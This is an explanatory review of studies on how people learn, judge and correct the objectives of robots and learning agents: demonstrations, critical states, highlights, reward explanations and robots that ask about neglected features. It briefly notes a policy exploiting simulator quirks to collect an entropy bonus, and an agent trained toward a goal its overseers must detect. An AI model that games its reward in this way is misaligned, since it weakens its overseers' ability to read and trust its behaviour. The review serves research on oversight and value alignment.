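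Lee (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, that he and his colleagues also scored the answers simply as right or wrong and found no significant difference between the versions. People taught with the full version may have made smaller mistakes without making significantly fewer of them. That can still be useful, because someone who expects a robot to take one step too many is better prepared than someone who expects it on the other side of the grid. But the researchers adopted regret as a measure after right-or-wrong scoring had shown no significant difference, so the 43 percent figure needs confirmation from a new experiment.

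The researchers did not randomly assign people between the full version and the other two. They ran the full version first because they needed to know how many extra examples people would receive before they could match the other versions to it. Differences between the people who signed up at different times could therefore have contributed to the result, though nothing suggests that they did.

The participants did not seem to notice how much they had learned, since their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the versions. In the skateboard game, people who got tests and corrections but no further help found the teaching less usable than people who only watched did. Several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. A robot's owner may therefore prefer a more pleasant lesson to one that shows her what she has misunderstood.

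### Learning from a robot's mistakes

Schoolteachers sometimes show students a wrong solution and have them explain the error. Rithika Narayan, who worked on the same project, tried this with the grid robots. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) compared three groups. One group took ordinary tests between the demonstrations. A second also had to explain each answer in writing. A third saw the robot take a wrong path, explained the error, and then gave the correct path with an explanation.

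The wrong paths came from participants' answers in the 2024 experiment. If most of those who failed a test had made the same mistake, Narayan used their path. If not, she looked for different paths that reflected the same false belief, for example that mud carries a smaller penalty than two steps, and used the most common one.

Studies in schools had found that the benefit of wrong examples often appears only later, so Narayan tested people immediately and again 24 to 36 hours later. Of the 39 participants, 30 came back for the second test. The results supported none of her six hypotheses. The three groups did not differ significantly in correct answers or regret on either test, or in how demanding they found the lessons.

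Between the two tests, the number of correct answers rose slightly in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that didn't. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret), though Narayan writes in her abstract that the findings suggest better retention. Only 8 of the 13 people who had explained their own answers returned for the second test, and those who had struggled may have been less likely to come back. The study was too small to confirm or refute the idea, and Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

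The written explanations were more informative than the scores. The mathematics behind all of these lessons assumes that people reason as in IRL. Two readers sorted the 363 explanations, written by 25 people, by type. Fifteen people mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, as in IRL. One of them described "testing my theory of green's value" (the recharging station was disguised as a green hexagon). Two people mostly copied earlier demonstrations, and most of the others restated the task or said how confused or confident they felt. Those who reasoned about costs generally did better on both tests than the rest, apart from one person whose explanations fitted no category.

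Narayan takes this as support for the assumption and suggests that roboticists might encourage such reasoning. But people may also write about costs once they have understood them. The comparison groups were tiny, and she reports no significance test for the difference. In the 2021 experiments, Lee and colleagues sorted participants' voluntary comments similarly. About a third of the comments resembled IRL when people had seen two or three demonstrations per game, and about two thirds when they had seen five. They cautioned that their tutorial, which named the features and explained that a weighted sum determined the score, may have led people to think that way.

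### A ceiling on subtle trade-offs

Looking back over this work, Narayan writes that people's understanding of nuanced policies seems to hit a ceiling, whatever the teaching method. The average share of correct answers illustrates this.

| Experiments | Easy tests | Medium tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (162 people) | 89% | 68% | 36% |
| 2022 (212 people) | 86% | 71% | 40% |

In the 2021 experiments, no group got more than half of the hard tests right, even though the five demonstrations in the larger experiment contained everything a perfect reasoner would have needed. The best group in 2022 got 45 percent right. In both years, people were less confident on harder tests, so they had at least some sense of what they hadn't understood.

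"Ceiling" may be too strong a word, because these were short online sessions and nobody has reported what people could do after a week with the same robot. The hard tests were also designed so that only a narrow range of weights leads to the right path. On the grid with three muddy squares, someone who thinks mud is as bad as two and a half extra steps, when it is really as bad as three, would choose the wrong path, but that path would be worse by only one step. Many wrong answers on such tests could come from people who understood the robot well enough for everyday purposes.

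In Lee's thesis, participants guessed the robot's reward weights at the end of each game. Lee checked only whether they had the signs right, meaning they knew what the robot was rewarded for and what it was penalized for. Between 52 and 59 percent did in every group and both games. The full version had reduced regret the most in the skateboard game, but 54 percent of the people taught with it there had the signs right, compared with 55 percent of those who had only watched demonstrations. Lee calls this a coarse first analysis. Still, it suggests that people can get better at predicting a robot's path without getting better at saying what its objective rewards.

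Each of these objectives had only three features, and the experimenters told people what they were. A real robot's objective may have dozens. Each pair of features is a possible trade-off to learn, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three features to 28 with eight. Brown and Niekum's software needed 17 moves to teach eight features to a learner that never forgets or miscalculates, and people needed help with just three. Introducing the features in stages might make objectives with more features manageable. The researchers suspect that this showed no benefit in 2022 because three features were too few, but they have not reported a test with more.

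Lee and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for a robot to tell people its weights, since it is difficult to work out the best path from a list of numbers, especially if there are many features or if a feature is as vague as aggressiveness. They cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues in which people seemed to understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompanied the numbers. But an owner who mainly wants to know whether the robot avoids mud or seeks it out might learn more from a list of which weights are positive and which are negative than many of the participants did from their lessons.

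None of the experiments asked people whether the robot's trade-offs were good. Participants could hardly have judged, because the experimenters had replaced the mud and recharging stations with colored shapes to keep people from relying on what they already believed about them. An owner who sees real mud would probably guess correctly, without any lesson, whether it adds to or subtracts from the robot's reward. But she would base her guess on what she wants from a delivery robot, so it would be least reliable if the robot's objective was misaligned.

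## Showing the decisive moments so that people can judge a learned policy

Before relying on a robot, a person has to judge whether its policy is good enough, not just predict what it will do. She can't review what it would do in every possible situation, so *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed showing people only the few situations, called critical states, in which the choice of action greatly affects the robot's expected reward. A self-driving car is in a critical state when the car in front slams on its brakes, but not when it is cruising on an empty highway.

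This method uses only the policy to select which moments to show. The method for teaching people the simulated car's objective, by contrast, selected examples by modeling what a viewer would conclude from them.

### Measuring how much a choice matters

Many methods of training a policy also produce an estimate of each action's value, which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. A state is critical if

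value of the best action − average value of all actions > threshold

When a laptop is in the way, the careful coffee robot scores the short route at −3 and the long one at −1. The average is −2, so the gap between the best score and the average is 1. When the table is empty, the scores are 0 and −1, and the gap is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, only the situation with the laptop is critical.

A second definition uses the policy's probabilities instead of its values. A state is critical if the policy strongly favors a few actions, which gives it a low entropy:

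−sum of P(action) × log P(action) < threshold

If the careful robot follows the noisy-rational model with β = 1, its entropy is 0.37 with the laptop there and 0.58 without it.

Ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. The researchers therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. The policy then learns to act purposefully only where its choice affects the reward. They found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the simulator to collect the bonus.

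A prospective user checks the robot's list of critical states for three kinds of fault. The robot may take the wrong action in a listed state. The list may omit a critical state, such as being at a red light, or include a needless one, such as when the robot brakes for a car that is still far away. If she decides to use the robot anyway, the list also helps her judge when to take over. She can leave the robot alone in situations like those she approved, and should take control in any situation she considers critical that is not on the list.

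### Which faults people noticed

To test how people respond to each kind of fault, the researchers invented sets of critical states for the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They divided 72 people into six groups. One group saw a correct set, four saw sets with a single fault, and the last saw no states but learned that the policy won 95 percent of the time.

People who saw the paddle move the wrong way trusted the policy significantly less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it, and thought it needed more help. Missing or needless states did not make any of these ratings significantly worse. The researchers suggest that Pong is so simple that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt.

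The participants also looked at six positions and said whether they would take control in each. Those who had seen a set with a missing or needless state more often said they would take control in the two critical positions, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who had seen the correct set would also have taken control, even though they had watched the policy handle similar positions correctly. With about 12 people per group, the experiment could detect only large effects. Still, it makes sense that a missing state is harder to notice than a wrong move, because the viewer has to think of something that isn't on the screen.

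### Two driving policies

The main study used policies the researchers had trained to steer a car past slower traffic in a simulator. They trained policy A for 10,000 iterations and policy B for only 3,000. On average, A crashed once every 700 time steps and B once every 640, so their overall records were similar, but B failed in a few simple situations that A could handle.

For each policy, the software recorded 10,000 time steps, sorted the most critical tenth of them into ten clusters of similar states, and showed the most critical state from each cluster. Two of the ten states shown for policy B were needless. Sixty people took part in three groups. One group saw these critical states, another saw the policies act in random states, and the third watched a minute of ordinary driving by each policy.

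Only people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). They also agreed more with A's critical states than with B's. Their trust ratings were higher for A, but not significantly.

In situations where the choice of action mattered, however, people who saw critical states were less inclined to take over from either policy than people in the other two groups. This was appropriate for A, but B couldn't handle two of the situations. Seeing critical states helped people tell the better policy from the worse one, but it also made them more willing to leave the worse one in charge. Everyone in the study could also compare the two policies, which someone who buys a single robot can't do.

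The study also didn't involve a misaligned objective. The researchers trained both policies on the same reward, but trained B for less time. They leave open what to conclude when a policy performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect people shouldn't trust such a policy, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

### Highlights and how viewers extrapolate from them

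*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) measured importance similarly, as the value of the best action minus that of the worst. Its software selects the five most important moments from an agent's 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots while avoiding ghosts. It turns each moment into a short clip that includes what happened just before and after. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used these summaries as the baseline in a user study.

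Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents each time they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with highlights as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and viewers thought it was about to be caught.

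Important moments can be nearly identical, so Amir and Amir also made a version of the summary that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in it and keeps the more important of the two. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weaker agents were 4.2 times as high with this version as with ordinary highlights. Many participants noted that the new summary showed the weakest agent being caught by a ghost.

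People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In the first experiment, when people compared the middle agent with the best one, highlights made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary don't realize how much it leaves out.

Viewers' guesses about the parts they aren't shown depend on how they extrapolate. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) considered two ways. A viewer may infer the agent's objective and work out which actions would serve it, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or may recall the most similar example and expect the same action, as in imitation learning. The researchers wrote software to choose the best examples for each kind of viewer and tested the chosen examples on 147 people.

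In one task, people predicted which drugs an agent would give a simulated HIV patient, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. About 78 percent described looking for similar examples, and only one person described reasoning about goals. People who saw the examples chosen for imitation got 45 percent right, compared with 33 percent for those who saw the examples chosen for IRL and 25 percent expected from guessing. In a grid world of colored tiles, the two kinds of summary led to similar accuracy, 38 and 37 percent. But people who described reasoning about goals in that task got 66 percent right, compared with 27 percent for those who described matching examples.

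So the best summary depends on the viewer and the task, and neither critical states nor highlights take this into account.

### Contrasting two paths and their rewards

Another approach is to explain the reward function itself. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) does this for reward functions learned from examples and stored in a neural network, where nobody can read off the weights. The method shows a viewer a path the agent took, an alternative from the same starting point, and the average reward per step that the learned function gives each. If the function gives a car 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving toward the next lane, the viewer can guess that it penalizes swerving.

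The test environment was a burning building on a small grid. The true reward was 10 points for each person rescued and 1 point for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. Suppose the agent can spend five steps either rescuing someone or using the extinguisher. The true reward averages 10 / 5 = 2 per step for the rescue and 5 / 5 = 1 for the extinguisher. If the learned function's averages were 0.5 for the rescue and 1 for the extinguisher, the contrast would show that it ranked the two options in the wrong order, even if the agent never attempted the rescue.

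The software tries each moment of a recorded run as a starting point, simulates alternatives, and keeps the pair of paths with the best total score on six criteria:

- a large difference in reward
- similar paths
- variety compared with earlier pairs
- an important starting state
- an alternative that the reward function would encourage
- short paths

To test the explanations, the researchers trained a neural network on 800 pairs and had it predict the rewards of new paths. Its predictions correlated with the learned function's real output at 0.60 at most, so they accounted for no more than 36 percent of the variation. A network trained on random pairs did much worse. Wehner and colleagues note that the learned function was noisy and often gave different rewards to similar-looking situations, which would make it hard for anyone to understand.

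The researchers did not test people, and no owner would go through 800 pairs. They also gave the network 46 features they had designed for this environment, such as the distance to the nearest person in danger. The network only had to reproduce the learned rewards, whereas an owner would also have to notice where they differed from what she wanted.

The criterion closest to critical states, important starting states, gave mixed results. Across 30 random weightings of the criteria, giving it more weight was associated with somewhat more informative pairs. But in three of four comparisons, the least informative set of pairs came from a weighting that gave it more than 0.9 out of 1. The formula for this criterion may partly explain the poor results. Wehner and colleagues describe it as negative entropy but print the formula for entropy itself. If their software maximized the printed formula,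 it favored the moments when the policy's choice of action was least certain.

### Recognizing an agent that is trying to lose

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether people can detect a wrong objective. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and then the ghosts, and a third to survive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' behavior and picked the agents' goals from a list of the four.

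| What people saw | Correct goal | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Description of its next move | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Image showing which parts of the screen influenced it | 22.5% | 24.4% |

With the video, people recognized the agent that was trying to lose a life in 45 of 100 answers, compared with the 25 expected from guessing. In 28 answers they mistook it for the agent that ate pills and ghosts, and in 21 for the one that was trying to survive. An agent that runs toward a ghost to die may look much like one that is trying to eat it.

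The reward forecast did slightly better for this goal, with 50.5 percent correct, although it did poorly overall. This agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the sign alone.

A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, which can be estimated for the descriptions of the next move. People chose "lose a life" in 86 of 400 answers. If they did much better on survival than on the other goals, and about equally well on all the others, roughly 23 of those answers were right. They would then have suspected the losing agent 23 percent of the time when it was there and 21 percent when it wasn't, so the descriptions would have barely helped them detect it.

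Choosing from a list is also easier than detecting a fault unprompted, because people could see from the list that an agent might be trying to lose. People's accuracy did not correlate with how easy they rated the task or how well they thought they understood the explanations. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with other tasks and explanations, in which people also performed poorly but were highly confident.

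A test with language models gave a similar result. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), people read sample responses and chose the model's objective from four options. They were right 39.9 percent of the time when software had selected the samples to represent the objective, and 25.5 percent of the time with random samples. Selecting the samples helped, but most answers were still wrong.

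### What a policy's own values leave out

Software that looks for critical states or highlights uses the policy's own value estimates, which depend on the objective it learned. The hasty coffee robot scores the short route at −1 and the long one at −2, whether or not a laptop is in the way, so the gap between its best action and the average is 0.5 on every table. The hasty robot therefore has no critical states at the threshold of 0.75 that made the laptop critical for the careful robot. The owner would never see the clip in which the hasty robot carries coffee over the laptop, because its objective gives the laptop no weight.

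She could still catch the fault by noticing that no laptop appears among the critical states. But in the Pong study, this kind of fault did not significantly lower people's trust.

A robot that was rewarded for passing over laptops would be easier to catch. Its choice of route would greatly affect its reward, so the software would select that moment and the owner would see the robot pass over the laptop. Critical states are therefore better at exposing an objective that rewards something harmful than one that ignores something important.

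Poor training can also distort the estimates. Amir and Amir warn that a weak agent may not recognize the states people consider important. Their participants significantly preferred highlights to other summaries only for the best agent, and one explanation they offer is that the weaker agents estimated value less accurately. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that two agents of very different ability can have similar highlights if they act alike in the most important moments.

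Several remedies choose the moments differently. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents, or showing where two agents would act differently. Comparing the careful and hasty robots would pick out the moment at the table with the laptop, but it requires already having a careful robot. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects moments by several criteria besides the difference in value.

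None of this helps if the recordings never include a situation that would reveal the problem. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Every clip from training would have shown it avoiding the lava and reaching the goal.

That agent's policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal and, as this suggested, the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava was in a different place. But the person reading the tree was a researcher examining an environment designed to produce that fault.

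## Robot arms that say what they have learned and what they are unsure of

Critical states are unlikely to reveal a feature that a robot's objective ignores. But if a person taught the robot that objective, her demonstrations may contain a sign that something was left out. Merker and colleagues wrote software that looks for this sign, names the missing feature and prompts the teacher for more demonstrations.

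### Why indifference and inattention look the same

If the coffee passes the laptop at varying distances, the person teaching the robot may be indifferent to the laptop or just busy with the cup. To represent both possibilities, the researchers replace the single β of the noisy-rational model with a separate attention value for each feature:

P(path | weights, attention) ∝ exp(sum of attention × weight × feature)

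The laptop feature's term disappears from the sum if its weight is zero, or if its weight is large but the person pays it no attention. People in these two cases would produce the same spread of paths, so no number of demonstrations could distinguish them. Partial attention is also ambiguous, because a weight of 6 with an attention of 0.5 gives the same product as a weight of 3 with an attention of 1.

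Standard IRL assumes that the person paid equal attention to everything. It therefore treats the varying distances as evidence that the laptop hardly matters, and the robot learns to be careless around the laptop even if the owner cares about it.

### Finding the neglected feature

The software measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature tends to vary less when people are trying to control it than when they neglect it. The same amount of variation can be high for one feature and low for another, so the researchers first simulated demonstrators attending to each possible combination of features to learn how much each feature typically varies with and without attention.

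The software then uses Bayes' rule to compare every set of features that the person might have neglected. Suppose there are only two features, cup tilt and distance to the laptop, and the four possible sets start out equally likely. The tilt barely varied, which has a likelihood of 0.8 if the person attended to it and 0.1 if she didn't. The distance varied a lot, which has a likelihood of 0.1 if she attended to it and 0.6 if she didn't. These numbers are invented.

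| Neglected features | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Distance to the laptop | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Cup tilt | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.10 |

The software picks the most probable set, so here the robot would ask about the laptop.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, and questions about them would waste the person's time. The researchers therefore told a language model, GPT-5.2, to select beforehand the features a typical person would consider necessary for the task and to leave out any whose importance was unclear. This keeps the questions relevant for most people, but the robot would never ask an owner about an unusual concern, such as keeping coffee away from one particular bowl.

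Merker and colleagues point out that demonstrations can also fail to teach a feature because it stays constant during training. The method can miss this failure too. If the laptop always stood at the far end of the table, the cup's distance from it might hardly vary, and the software would probably conclude that the person had been controlling that distance carefully.

### Learning from two sets of demonstrations

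Once the robot has named a feature, such as the laptop, the person gives new demonstrations that concentrate on it and may pay less attention to the cup. If the software pooled all the demonstrations and assumed equal attention to both throughout, it would treat the early ones as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter and the later ones as evidence that the cup doesn't.

Instead, it looks for a single set of weights that fits both sets of demonstrations, but with different attention values for each. It assumes the person paid little attention to the laptop and a lot to everything else in the first set, and the reverse in the second. Each set then mainly determines the weights of the features the person was paying attention to.

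The researchers tested this in simulation with an arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five more. The software generally recovered the true objective better than versions that asked about random features, and came close to a version that knew which features the teacher had neglected. Neglecting a feature did not always do harm, since the arm happened to keep the cup at a good height above the table even when the teacher ignored height.

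### Twelve people and a Franka arm

Merker and colleagues then tested whether naming a feature helps human teachers. Twelve participants guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. The experimenters told participants that the robot was bad at the task and should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. They repeated these four aims before each condition and asked participants to focus only on what the robot didn't understand.

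Every participant taught the robot in all three conditions, in varying order. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first acted out the objective it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, in words that an experimenter read aloud. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations to an arm that had learned too little about distance from people and three to one that had learned too little about distance from the laptop.

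The researchers combined each person's demonstrations with a fixed initial set, had the software learn an objective from them, and used the true objective to score the paths the software favored.

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| Acted out its learned objective | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

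The verbal explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), and watching the robot did no better than having no guidance (p = 0.966). In both these conditions, the new demonstrations made the robot's objective slightly worse. But the effects are small. If the scale is the same as in the simulations, where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test paths, the explanation gained about 2 percent of that range.

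Participants' reports help explain why watching the robot didn't work. After the robot named a feature, participants overwhelmingly said that they had emphasized it. After watching the robot's motion, they often misidentified the feature it had learned badly. They knew all four aims and that the robot was making a mistake, so their task was much easier than that of an owner who suspects nothing. But they saw only one movement before each set of demonstrations, and might have done better after several.

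### How much of the gain came from the weighting

The conditions in the table above differ in how the robot learned as well as in how it asked. The researchers used separate attention values only for demonstrations that followed a verbal explanation, because only then could the robot reasonably assume what the person was attending to. When they treated these demonstrations like ordinary ones, the change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions.

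They also tried the reverse, applying the separate attention values in all three conditions. The verbal explanation still gave the best results, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). So the study doesn't show that a verbal explanation leads people to give better demonstrations. Its clearest benefit is that the robot can interpret a demonstration as being about a specific feature. With an unprompted demonstration, the robot has no basis for that interpretation, even if the person happened to focus on the right feature.

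After an explanation, people's paths varied more on the features the robot hadn't named, perhaps because they had relaxed about those. But the average distance from the laptop was almost the same, at 0.380 on the researchers' scale after an explanation and 0.378 with no guidance. Distances also varied more from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.137 after an explanation and 0.062 with no guidance. Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the question in two ways. Some tried to show a safe working distance and came closer to the laptop than before, while others moved the mug as far away as they could.

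Participants did not find the verbal explanations significantly less demanding, and only five of the twelve preferred them. Another five preferred to watch the robot first. One of these five said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to teach from scratch. One of the two who preferred no guidance said knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more" about how to correct it.

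The robot always named the right feature in this study, so we don't know how people would respond if it asked about the wrong one. The method is meant to distinguish indifference from inattention, but the experimenters told participants to care about all four features, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent. A person who didn't mind how close the mug came to the laptop might invent a preference to be helpful if the robot asked her to focus on it. The researchers suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

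### Explaining the weights or the behavior

The robot in this study told people what it was uncertain about, but not what it had learned. It could have been wrong about something else it was certain of. Explaining the objective it had learned would have given people a chance to notice the mistake.

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared many ways of explaining objectives in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). The more features an objective had, the less well people understood it and the higher the workload they reported. Giving people information about the objective directly worked well regardless of the number of features, although complete or nearly complete information increased their workload. The next best approach was abstractions, which group related features. For objectives with many features, abstractions were associated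 with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

This is better news for telling people the weights than Lee and colleagues had expected from their work with grid robots. Part of the difference could lie in what a test measures, since someone who has just read the weights will find questions about weights easy. In her doctoral thesis, Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed four measures of how well a person's idea of an objective matches the robot's. She tested them on people and used factor analysis, a way of finding which measures rise and fall together. The measures fell into two groups:

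- feature alignment, which is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's
- policy alignment, which is how similar the behavior is that follows from them

People can predict a robot's behavior correctly even when they are wrong about its weights. The careful coffee robot has a laptop weight of −3, and it would go around the laptop with any weight below −1. An owner who thinks the weight is −2 therefore still predicts the right route. If the real weight were −1.1 and she thought it was −0.9, she would be almost right about the weight but wrong about the route. Lee's thesis may be an example of people predicting behavior without knowing the weights, since more intensive teaching helped them predict a robot's path but not say which features had positive weights.

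To detect a misaligned objective, a person may need to understand both the weights in the robot's objective and the behavior they produce. She could learn from the weights that the robot ignores laptops, even before it encounters one. If she also understands the behavior, she can tell whether an odd-looking weight will have any effect on her table.

### How much detail to leave out

People designed the abstractions in the 2022 study by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had software create them by maximizing

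score = informativeness − price × complexity

An abstraction's informativeness is the number of bits it preserves about the reward, and its complexity is the number of bits it preserves about the features. A higher penalty on complexity leads to fewer, broader groups.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be on any of eight squares, whose rewards are 9, 10, 10, 11, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Naming the exact square takes 3 bits. An abstraction with two groups, "about 10" and "about 2", takes only 1 bit, but someone who relies on it misjudges a square's reward by half a point on average.

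Sanneman and her colleagues tested such abstractions on people in two tasks, one where a robot navigated a grid and one where it collected colored samples. In both, people had a higher workload with more complex abstractions and understood the features less well with abstractions that preserved the rewards less accurately. Accuracy was also related to how well people understood the robot's behavior in the grid task, but not in the color task, where the explanations were harder to display clearly.

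An abstraction designed this way could leave out what an owner most needs to know. Informativeness is an average over situations, so a distinction that matters in only a few of them adds little to the score, however important it is in those few. If one table in a thousand had a laptop on it, the software could merge tables with and without laptops and barely lower the score. The owner would then read an accurate summary of the robot's usual priorities that didn't mention the laptop.

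People may also need more than one kind of explanation. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, researchers showed 124 people a software agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw maps of what the agent was focusing on, some saw bars with its forecasts of each type of reward, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

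### Transparent value alignment

Sanneman calls the larger goal transparent value alignment. A robot infers a person's objective from their actions and explains what it has inferred. The person uses the explanation to find the gaps and decide what to teach next, and the process repeats. The explanation therefore has to show how the robot's current objective differs from the person's, which is a more specific purpose than helping them predict what the robot will do.

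Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, argue that a robot working with people on several goals of differing importance has to both listen and express itself, because failing at either could leave the team with mismatched values. Several objectives can fit the same observations, so Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, offer a framework for checking which one a robot has learned and improving it.

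Few studies so far have had people check a system's alignment themselves. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, mentions two in which people explored parts of a system or interacted with it to assess alignment. One is Sanneman and Shah's work on the two kinds of alignment. The review concludes that researchers don't yet understand well how to assess alignment while people and machines keep influencing each other.

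### A robot that looks where it expects an object to go

A robot can also show its teacher what it has learned without interrupting the lesson. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that learns to sort objects into bins by watching a person. When she picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin it expects her to choose. She then puts the object in the correct bin, and the robot updates its estimate of her objective.

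The robot bases its guess about the correct bin on all the objectives it still considers possible, and turns toward that bin faster when it is more confident. Suppose it gives a 70 percent probability to the rule that objects belong in the nearest bin and 30 percent to the rule that they belong in the bin with the same shape. If the teacher picks up an object for which the two rules give different bins, the robot turns toward the nearest bin at about 70 percent of its top speed.

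In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort two rings of objects into three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Some learners began with no preference among the rules, and others had a strong bias toward the nearest bin. A third kind could not represent shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring. Everyone taught first without feedback and then with it.

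| Learner | Effect of feedback on what it learned | Effect on the teacher's estimate of what it had learned |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | No significant change | More accurate for both rules |
| Biased toward the nearest bin | Improved | No significant change |
| Unable to represent shape | Got worse | More accurate for the outer ring |

The last row is the most relevant to catching a wrong objective. When the learner was missing a feature, feedback to teachers made its performance worse, because they kept giving examples it could not use. But the teachers eventually realized that it would never learn the rule. In simulations, ideal teachers who got no feedback substantially overestimated what such a learner had understood.

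Merker's robot could not have revealed this problem in words, because it can only name features on its own list. Huang and colleagues' learner didn't detect that it was missing anything either, but it kept guessing wrong, and the teacher could see that its guesses ignored shape. She also had advantages over the people watching the Franka arm: she saw a new guess with every object, chose the objects herself, and could compare each guess with a single correct answer.

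The effect was weaker with a physical robot. Seventeen students taught a PR2, a robot with a head and two arms, which used only its gaze to indicate the bin. It began with a bias toward the nearest bin, the case in which feedback had helped learning most. The experimenters didn't explain the gaze, and only nine students realized it was related to what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was looking at the object's original position or nodding. Feedback improved the robot's learning when those nine taught it, but not when the other eight did. Hardly anyone noticed the changes in speed.

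Students who worked out what the gaze meant may also have been more attentive teachers. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, although the eight students who misunderstood the gaze had the same practice and showed no such gain. The researchers describe the PR2 results as trends.

### When telling works better than showing

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared teaching through language with teaching by demonstration, using people as both teachers and learners. In an online game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot character around a screen and collect objects. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points depending on its shape and color, but the learner could not see the values. A teacher who could see the values watched each round and then either sent a text message or played the same round as a demonstration.

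The teacher saw the values and positions of the objects in every condition, and also their shapes and colors in half of the conditions. The table gives the average final scores of 164 pairs after ten rounds.

| | Text messages | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher saw shapes and colors | 100 | 98 |
| Teacher didn't see them | 59 | 105 |

Learners with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher with a different view didn't help on average. Those teachers couldn't write that pink circles were valuable, so they wrote about the positions of objects in the round that had just ended, which didn't help in the next one. Demonstrations worked equally well whether the teacher had the same view or a different one, because the learner could see which objects the teacher collected and notice what they had in common.

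But demonstrations were less precise. If a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether it was valuable because it was pink, a circle, or both. Learners who had seen demonstrations tended to favor circles of every color. Only those who got messages from a teacher with the same view gave the right importance to the most valuable combination of shape and color.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that simulated agents taught harder tasks more effectively with language than with demonstrations, and noted that this agreed with experiments on people. One of those studies was *Show or tell?* by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), whose first experiment had 416 participants and varied the complexity of the lesson. This suggests that words become more useful as an objective gains features, provided the robot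 and the person understand the words in the same way.

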